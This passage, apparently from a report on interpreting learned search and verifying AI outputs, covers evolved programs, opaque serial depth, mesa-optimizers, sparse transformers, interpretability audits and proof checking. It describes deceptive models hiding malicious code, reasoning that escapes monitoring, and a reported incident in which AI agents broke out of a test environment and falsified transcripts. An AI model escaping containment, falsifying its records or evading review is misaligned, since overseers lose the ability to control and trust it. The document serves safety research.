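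This is a good result for code as a format, since readers could fully explain the program after a few days of study. But they were experts in exactly this subject, and the program contained a clean idea, which evolved programs don't always do.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examined programs that FunSearch had produced for packing items into as few bins as possible. Items arrive one at a time, and a written procedure puts each into the bin with the highest priority. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. Its creators had said that its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez applied a stricter test, which was whether a reader can correctly and efficiently predict a program's results.

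One program, c12, is for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It amounts to a table:

| Space left after adding the item | Priority |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 4 |
| Up to 3 | 3 |
| Up to 5 | 2 |
| Up to 7 | 1 |
| Up to 9 | 0.9 |
| Up to 12 | 0.95 |
| Up to 15 | 0.97 |
| Up to 21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

Anyone can read this program, but four of its nine rows never affect a choice. An empty bin is always available and would have at least 50 units left, so it scores 0.99, higher than any bin in those four rows. The program therefore either fills a bin almost completely or leaves plenty of room. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 could never be filled. The smallest item size and the supply of empty bins come from the task and don't appear in the code. A reader also can't tell from the code that c12 uses about 2% fewer bins than a standard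 method on long lists of items but does worse on lists of fewer than 90.

Another program, c14, is only a few lines long and much harder to follow. For an item of size *s*, a bin with *b* units free and a maximum capacity *c*, it computes

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

It then reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly. Finally, it subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, going by their order in the list. Whether an item goes into the seventh bin therefore depends partly on what is in the sixth.

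Herrmann and Pallez gave up on understanding c14 from its code and instead compared its choices with those of a familiar method, item by item. They found that c14 put an item in a bin it would fill exactly, if there was one. Otherwise it usually chose the emptiest bin that would have more than about 20 units left after adding the item, and opened a new bin if there was none. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code, and this summary still misses some of what c14 does. Herrmann and Pallez point out that a complete black box would have required the same experiments.

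c14's obscurity gave it no advantage in this case. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a rule with two adjustable numbers, one for how tight a good fit must be and one for how much room to leave otherwise. The rule used slightly fewer bins than c14 on the kind of problem c14 was made for. They concede that knowing a better method existed may have helped them find theirs.

### Constants and lost reasons

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs on 16 tasks by four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types. The most common type was adjusting numbers. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer, but each was more likely to improve the score.

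In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the first one and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In the programming-contest tasks, which started from large programs, length and the number of constants changed little. A reader can see a constant such as 0.97 in the code, but there may be no explanation for its value except that the program scored well with it. The same is true of a weight in a neural network. Programmers already write neural networks as fairly short programs that read an enormous table of constants. Evolved programs differ from these only in degree, in that they have far fewer constants.

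The edit history doesn't supply the missing reasons either. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements. The language model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. An auditor asking why a particular line is there may find that another line would have worked just as well.

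One of their findings could make the programs easier to read. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust the constants, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. Engineers could therefore stop a run early, study the design of a simpler program, and leave the constants to a separate tuner.

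Even skilled programmers struggle with the volume of programs. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, showed eight engineers and researchers a run that had produced 50 programs. The participants said that the code and scores did not convey what strategy each program used. Two of them found the language model's own short description of each change most helpful. A researcher on the team regularly pasted programs into ChatGPT and asked for the idea behind them. These shortcuts are sensible, but they require the reader to trust the language model, which is the opaque part of the system. Checking a description against the code takes the effort that the description was meant to save.

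### Selecting for readability

AlphaEvolve's developers evidently value readable code for practical reasons but don't insist on it. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) lists the advantages of the rule being readable code, including that engineers can debug it and predict what it will do. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that an AlphaEvolve circuit design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the company's next AI chips.

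In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) sought to explain how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that predicted each player's next move, and made readability part of each program's score. Their data covered 411 people and four language models, playing 300-round games against simple computer opponents.

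The evaluator measured how well each program predicted the moves and its Halstead effort, an estimate of how long a person would need to understand the code. The estimate depends on how many operations and values the code contains and how many of these are distinct. For each kind of player, many programs predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity. Wang and colleagues kept those whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best and studied the simplest.

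The simplest programs for human players and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both learn how well each of the player's own moves works after each combination of previous moves, and both try to predict the opponent. They differ mainly in how they make that prediction. The human program counts how often the opponent has played each move, which takes three numbers. The Gemini program uses nine, because it counts each move separately for each possible previous move. This might explain why Gemini won more often. The best evolved programs predicted every kind of player at least as well as a neural network did.

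That is encouraging, but the problem is tiny, and Halstead effort is a crude measure of readability. It ignores whether the variable names make sense, and a short program such as c14 might score fairly well. Wang and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses about the players. A program can predict Gemini's moves without working as Gemini does, so reading it can't replace examining Gemini's weights.

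Users can also encourage readable programs through the examples they provide. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a method that worked for every size of a problem, they showed AlphaEvolve good solutions only for small sizes. They report that this restriction seemed to produce more fundamental ideas.

### Search in plain sight

When Georgiev and colleagues needed only a good answer to a problem, they asked AlphaEvolve for programs that search for one. Each program receives the best answer so far and tries to improve on it within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. Such a program fits the definition of a learned optimizer, since an outer process selected it and it searches for whatever scores well. But it didn't emerge unexpectedly, because the researchers set up the system to produce it.

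Search of this kind is usually easy to spot in code. A reader can look for a loop that generates candidates, a line that scores them and a line that keeps the best. The scoring line also shows the objective. Researchers needed probes and close study of the weights to learn as much about the Sokoban networks. Code can still obscure a search, for example by calling an outside solver in a single line.

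Recognizing that a program runs a search is easier than predicting what the search will find. Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs from their search mode are hard to interpret, but that mathematicians can study the final answer instead. That is enough in mathematics, where the answer is the goal. But a robot would run a new search in every room, and nobody could inspect all the resulting plans beforehand.

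The bin-packing programs show that an objective nobody chose can also appear in readable code. The written procedure compares all the bins and picks the one with the highest priority, so it is a search one step deep, and the evolved function supplies its score. People wanted to use few bins, but the evolved score favours certain gaps, which leads to few bins only for the item sizes in the tests. On one other range of sizes, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on Herrmann and Pallez's chart. The maze agent that learned to head for red objects failed in the same way, but in the bin-packing programs anyone can read the faulty score.

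Selecting for the shortest program may favor programs that use search. One doubt about the compression argument for learned search was whether a procedure that is short as code is also simple as a pattern of weights. That doubt doesn't apply when the learned content is code and selection is based on the code's length. "Try every plan and return the best" is a very short program, but its text gives almost no idea which plan it will return. A designer who rewards brevity to get readable programs could therefore get programs that are easy to read but hard to predict.

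It is unclear how strong this effect is. The simplest programs in the rock-paper-scissors study update small tables of numbers and do not search through long plans. A limit on running time would also make exhaustive search less likely.

### What no checker can decide

Automated tools could help us read the programs, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits what they can determine. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program in a general-purpose language whether the program has that property.

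No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever send the command "full speed" to a robot's motors, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could do this. Take any program *P*, and write a new program that simulates *P*, discards its output, and then sends "full speed". The new program sends the command exactly when *P* halts, so the checker would reveal whether *P* halts, which no algorithm can do for every *P*.

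The theorem only rules out a single method that always gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove facts about a particular program, and a checker can be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects harmless programs. Restricting the language can also make proofs easier. For example, the C coding rules at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require every loop meant to end to have a limit that a checking tool can confirm.

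If every program halts and the number of possible inputs is finite, testing each input would settle any question about the output. Testing them all is often impossible in practice. A program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take 585 years. If the number of possible inputs is infinite and the length of a loop can depend on the input, some questions remain undecidable even though every program halts.

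A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. It is hard to understand because of its size. Replacing it with a program in an unrestricted language makes each step easier to read but removes the guarantee that the calculation will finish.

### Writing a whole AI system as code

In 2024, some AI safety researchers proposed "constructability", an approach they hope will replace most learned weights with ordinary code. Language models would write AI systems in plain code, one change at a time. People and other AI models would review each change, and the system would have to pass tests and simulations before anyone used it. Early versions would keep small neural networks for narrow jobs. The researchers mainly had in mind a collection of limited services, such as one function for washing dishes and another for walking the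 dog. In their most ambitious version, a language model would write a plain-code replacement for a language model.

Their best evidence is the chess engine Stockfish, which had no neural network before 2020. Its rating rose from 2748 in the first version to 3528 in the tenth, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the usual rating formula, the tenth version would take about 99% of the points against the first. A readable program can become far stronger than any human player without its code getting longer.

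But chess has exact rules, and Stockfish's developers could test each change by having the program play thousands of games, while there is no such test for a household. Much of Stockfish's strength also comes from searching millions of positions, so someone who knows all 14,000 lines of code may still be unable to say why it made a particular move. The developers also added a neural network in 2020 because the program played better with it.

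General knowledge would need much more code. The proposers estimated that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that is 100 million lines, which they thought comparable to macOS. Cyc's 30 million assertions suggest how hard it is to keep such a collection in order.

The proposers' prototype recognized flowers by combining small networks for parts such as petals. It scored below 80% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while an ordinary network scored 92%. One reader suggested a harder trial in which they would rebuild a very small language model that writes children's stories and show how its characters would treat one another.

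Another reader raised the concern that the AI writing the code might intend harm. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that look innocent, or at worst slightly careless, but do something malicious. If an untrusted AI writes the code, reviewers have to catch every bug, since any of them might be deliberate. The proposers' working assumption is that the AI is not deeply deceptive. That is a large assumption, because the plan needs a very capable language model to write the code, and that model's opacity is the reason for wanting plain code.

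### Reviewing a million lines

Writing large amounts of code has since become much easier. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. At the peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

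The final change added just over a million lines. A person reading ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would need about 210 working days to read them once. Sumner read many of them next to the original but relied mainly on other checks. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line, instructed to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, all had to pass.

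Nineteen known faults still got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked the result of an operation that added a file to a list. The operation always runs in Zig, but in Rust it runs only in test builds, because the compiler removes the whole line from the released program. A reviewer who compared the two lines by eye would have thought the translation was correct.

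As with Haskell's type system, the choice of language provided some assurance that didn't depend on anyone reading the code. Rust's compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, a frequent cause of crashes in the old version. The exceptions are sections programmers have marked as unsafe, which make up about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

Bun shows that AI can produce and maintain plain code on a scale that seemed out of reach in 2024. It is weaker evidence that people can understand such code, because the translation kept the structure that Bun's team already knew. The team also had the original to compare it with and a thorough set of tests. A plain-code replacement for a language model would have neither a familiar structure nor an original program that anyone could read.

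Ordinary software teams are already short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They did, and each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company saw no obvious loss of quality, because the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, but that measure only reflects problems that somebody noticed.

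*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code for AI research. By mid-2026, regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. Throughout this period, a second person reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The reviewed share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. Among contributors who appeared to run fleets of AI agents, the reviewed share fell from about 50% to below 30%.

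Developers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some who regard human review as a bottleneck and others who want people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." AI reviewers catch real faults, as they did in Bun. But if the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code, both may miss the same faults, and a deceptive model would be reviewing its own work.

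## Which design choices make hidden search less likely or easier to find?

A lookup table can never be a learned optimizer, because it only returns stored answers. An outer architecture can therefore rule out hidden search, but this one gives up almost all capability. Suppose the household robot had a camera with only 16 × 16 pixels, each black or white. A table would need an entry for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷. Nothing it learned about one image would help with another, even if the only difference was a cup one pixel further to the left.

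Hubinger and colleagues discussed milder restrictions in 2019, such as smaller networks, less memory between steps, narrower tasks and a penalty on running time. All of them reduce useful ability, some much more than others.

### Small networks and narrow tasks

A network can be too small to search, but it may then also lack a useful skill. Among the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, the smallest always wrote "a" instead of "an" and lacked the planning needed to choose between them. Larger models also planned more when the researchers steered them towards a particular later word in ordinary prose.

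A size limit can also make hidden search more likely, because it favours compact procedures, and search can be one of those. Shrinking a network therefore helps reliably only once it is too small to hold a search procedure. A very small network may also be unable to represent the intended objective accurately, so if it did learn to search, it would have to search for an approximation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that large capacity reduces these approximation errors but makes a learned optimizer more likely.

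Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping tasks narrow by building many limited AI services that together do what one general system would. How practical this is depends on how well the work divides. Something still has to decide which service to use and when, and if a learned network does this, its task is broad again. Predicting text is also a broader task than it looks, because people wrote the text and a model of their choices would help predict it.

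### Memory and hidden steps

A network can compare ten plans at the same time, but it has to work through the moves within each plan in order. Limiting how many steps it can take in sequence therefore limits how far ahead it can search.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two points that people can read, where each operation takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

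The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being enormously larger than the network. Without this size limit, every function would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table can replace any long calculation.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest length the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, because information from a transformer's late layers can get back to its early layers only through the tokens it writes. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text, where people can read it.

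Other designs remove this bottleneck. The table compares them for a model with 60 layers (*L*), 4,096 numbers per token (*D*) and 131,072 tokens (*T*). It ignores constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Design | How a hidden calculation can continue | Growth of the longest hidden chain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Only until the next token | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,740 |
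| Recurrent network | From token to token, through its internal state | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| Transformer with 1,000 unreadable intermediate "thoughts" | Through every thought | 1,000 times the first row | 1.7 million |
| Any network with a permanent, unreadable memory | Through anything stored earlier | No limit | No limit |

Keeping a language model's long reasoning in text probably limits the model's capabilities less than the other restrictions, since it can still take as many steps as it needs. This makes a long search more likely to be visible in the text, but doesn't prevent search. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before Anthropic adopts a significant algorithmic advance, it now assesses how easy it would be to monitor models built with it.

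Losing its memory hurts a network's performance more if the network doesn't write. For example, a Sokoban network solved far fewer levels after researchers erased its stored plans.

Low depth also offers less protection than it seems to. Under widely believed conjectures, very shallow circuits can't solve a standard class of planning problems. But that result is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't establish whether 11,662 steps are enough to plan a route around a kitchen. Leela's chess network does some look-ahead in a single pass.

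The measured depth also depends on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google language model, drafts a whole stretch of text and then revises it in up to 48 rounds, usually stopping after 12 to 16. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 23,571 if people can read the intermediate drafts, only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they can't, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of rounds.

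*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers a simpler rule that would count any point where the model outputs only a few bits at a time as interpretable. This rule would give the same low score to a model that reasons in English and one that reasons in its own symbols. But a narrow channel also creates pressure during training to pack as much information as possible into each symbol, and limiting a concept to yes or no has the same weakness.

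The household robot has a hidden chain of this kind. To predict several steps ahead, its planner feeds the world model's unlabelled description of the room back into the world model once for each step. Anyone can read the loop, but the hidden calculation that runs through it gets longer as the robot plans further ahead.

### Why a time penalty can produce cruder goals

A penalty on description length favours search, as in the long maze example, because a search procedure takes fewer bits than a stored route. A penalty on running time instead favours answers worked out in advance during training, such as a stored route, which can be followed without exploring dead ends. However, a stored route is useless in a new maze.

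Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword", because training can also work out part of the objective in advance, leaving the search with a proxy that is quicker to evaluate. Suppose a learned search has 1,000 units of time to choose a cleaning plan. Judging how clean a plan would leave the room takes 50 units, but estimating how much dust would end up in the vacuum cleaner takes one unit. The search can therefore compare 20 plans by cleanliness or 1,000 by dust. If collecting more dust means a cleaner room in every training home, the best of the 1,000 plans will probably clean better than the best of the 20. Training then favours the dust objective, which fails in a home with a potted plant, where the search can collect more dust by vacuuming up the soil.

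Evolution seems to have produced the same shortcut. People care directly about food and pain, which are easier to act on than the spread of their genes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child whose only goal is to spread its genes. To see a reason to avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

A time penalty may make learned search rarer but give it a worse objective when it does occur. Both effects are hypotheses, and their relative size probably depends on how much computation the intended objective requires. A simpler substitute would save little computation for "get boxes onto targets" but could save a great deal for "keep the family safe".

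### Can the smallest circuit contain a goal-directed process?

The strictest penalty on computation would select the smallest possible boolean circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops. If a program repeats an operation a thousand times, the equivalent circuit needs a thousand copies of the gates for that operation. Counting gates therefore penalizes running time, unlike counting lines of code.

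In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning a process that pursues its own goal and solves the problem only because doing so serves that goal. Christiano suspected that it couldn't. Suppose a circuit has a million gates and uses 50,000 of them to work out whether a good prediction would serve its goal. If the answer is always yes, an engineer could replace those gates with a fixed "yes", which would also prevent the circuit from ever answering "no". The new circuit would solve the problem with 950,000 gates, so the original wasn't the smallest.

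This is difficult to turn into a proof because Christiano had no precise definition of a daemon, and the parts of the calculation might be too tangled to separate. In the extreme case, the circuit could be encrypted, so no efficient method could extract the useful part. Christiano also thought the question mattered mainly as a route to better concepts, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simplicity.

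In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues offered a related conjecture, which they called speculative: neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Within months, Hubinger had found the counterargument that solving some problems requires learning.

Suppose a circuit has to predict how any household appliance will behave after seeing 20 recordings of it. There are too many possible appliances to store an answer for each, so the smallest circuit may be an optimizer that searches for a model that fits the recordings and then predicts with it. The model it finds could also be a daemon, one that fits the recordings because this serves some other goal and predicts badly later. Christiano's trick of cutting out the wasteful reasoning doesn't work here, because the circuit builds that reasoning afresh from each set of recordings instead of storing it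 in its fixed gates.

The counterargument is fairly convincing, but the daemon in this example comes from the learning inside the circuit, and selection for small circuits may still never produce one by itself. If so, designers could try to make the inner learning penalize computation as well, though it is unclear whether this could work through every layer of learning. Nobody has a practical way to find the smallest circuit for a problem of this size, so even if the conjecture were true, it would not directly cover networks trained by gradient descent.

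### Networks trained to be read

Designers can also accept that a network may learn to search and try to make its workings easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made transformers easier to follow by training them with nearly every weight set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and zeroed the rest, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections for a person to trace.

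The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values while keeping the error low. The parts left unfrozen are the circuit for that task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

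The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. Removing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model alone sharply reduced performance on that task.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. This is strong evidence of readability, because they used their explanation of the circuit to predict an error in new cases. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

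Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build a series of weight-sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

In the work announced by leogao (2025), explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple. Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the announcement that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

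An option that takes less compute is to train a sparse model to correspond to an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that convert each model's internal numbers into the other's. In one test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest using this method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

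Later work supports part of the original result and casts doubt on another part. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated pipeline to look for explanations of single weights that hold across all of a model's training data, since a weight can do different jobs in different circuits. It tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense language model Pythia-70m. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had such an explanation, a far larger share than in the dense ones. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which replicated the main OpenAI results, presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match what the full model computes. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that freezing parts of a model at their average values is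 an imperfect test of whether a circuit matches the full model's computation.

Sparsity might even encourage search. Hubinger and colleagues list sparse connections among the constraints that push training towards simple solutions, and they expect this pressure to favour learned optimizers. The task of closing quotation marks can't test that idea because it doesn't need search. Researchers could instead train sparse and dense networks on Sokoban, then compare how often each kind learns to plan and how long researchers take to find the plans.

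### What current tools can read

Most networks in use are dense, so researchers have to interpret them with tools built after training. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how earlier hopes for these tools faded. By 2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific safety problems.

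Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now gives more weight to safety work that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A design that limits hidden steps is somewhat less useful if models can do more within the limit.

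Current tools are best at finding which concepts are active inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested without saying so. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could carry useful information in its wording without being true. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

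Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the original lens revealed a limited workspace of concepts that a model can put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning. More automatic processing happens outside this workspace, so the lens could miss a search carried out there.

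Single neurons are also easier to label than many researchers had thought. *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, single directions of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The review considers this important progress but disputes that interpretability is nearly solved. To find hidden search, an auditor would also need to know how the neurons work together. The auditor could label every neuron "route to the left", "blocked" or "near the goal" without knowing whether the network compares routes or follows a learned rule.

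Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviour that fine-tuning had added to a model. Neurons were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

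Investigators don't always have access to such tools. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and could not query the main model involved. The evaluation organization METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined.

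### When an audit finds no search

An audit that finds no search is strong evidence of its absence only if the audit would probably have detected search that was there. Suppose an auditor thinks a network is equally likely to contain search or not, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the probability of search from 50% to about 5% if the method detects 95% of real cases, but only to about 41% if it detects 30%.

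There are good reasons to expect a low detection rate in large models. Researchers found search in Sokoban networks, but they knew the rules, could guess that a plan would look like a route across the board, and had a network that stored numbers for every square. Nobody knows what form a plan would take inside a model that negotiates contracts or runs a household. An auditor has to guess what to look for and then check that the model uses it. The check is needed because Ma and Rui could read rhymes inside two of their models at points where those models didn't use them.

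Behavioural tests can miss hidden search. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models scored worse on questions about it, but most of the unlearning methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, a network could pass every test for planning in the situations an auditor tried and still search in others.

Auditors could measure their detection rate on networks known to contain search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this type of test for hidden misbehaviour. AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the text descriptions did better than those without. A similar test for search would need large models that contain a known search procedure, but a procedure planted by researchers might be easier to find than one that training had developed and spread through the whole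 network.

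## What can be guaranteed while the learned part stays opaque?

An auditor who can't tell whether a network performs search internally can still check its outputs. Suppose an unreadable network outputs 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051. One multiplication confirms the answer, regardless of how the network produced it or whether it has an objective of its own.

To use this method more widely, people write down a property *S* that every output should have. A checker, which is a program that people can read, then tests each output before anything else uses it. The checker is *sound* if, for every input *x* and output *y*,

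checker accepts (*x*, *y*) ⇒ *S*(*x*, *y*) is true

This condition doesn't depend on the learned part, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only *S*. A hidden search could still pick whichever passing output best served its own objective. Soundness also doesn't ensure that any output will pass. If a checker rejects every attempted proof, the problem stays open, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil needs a safe fallback when its checker rejects every proposed action.

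### A proof too long to read

Mathematics is the strongest case for output checking, because a proof contains everything a checker needs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

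The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. A person reading ten lines a minute for eight hours a day would need almost ten years to read it once. Alpöge hadn't mastered all of it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports his warning that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

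Lean splits an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, once earlier lines have established that *n* is a multiple of 4 and that every multiple of 4 is even, a later line can state that *n* is even. A small piece of code called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. It does this without using an overview of the argument, and it applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the step. Anyone who doubts a step can check it by hand.

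The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. Their certificate depends on Lean's kernel, which could have a bug. Lean has had bugs before, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) names two of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, because even files with a valid proof could contain malicious code.

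A kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one people care about. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib well before the proof existed. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. So people only had to read that statement and the definitions behind it, rather than 17 million lines of code, to know what had been proved.

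A proof can also rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the original proof added no unproven assumptions. On November 29, Axiom Math announced an extension to further zeta functions. The extension also passes the checker, but it adds three axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they stand for. Until then, the checker has established only that the extension holds if the three axioms do.

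### Shorter, but not yet understood

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers published a version of about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in about 16 working days at the same pace, and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Volunteers had tried to shorten the original by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this removed only about 8% of the code, and what remained never compiled. Claude wrote all of the new versions and replaced some parts of the proof with entirely different arguments. The checker could test the result from scratch, and it passed, so letting an opaque model rewrite a proof that nobody fully understands was less alarming than it would normally be.

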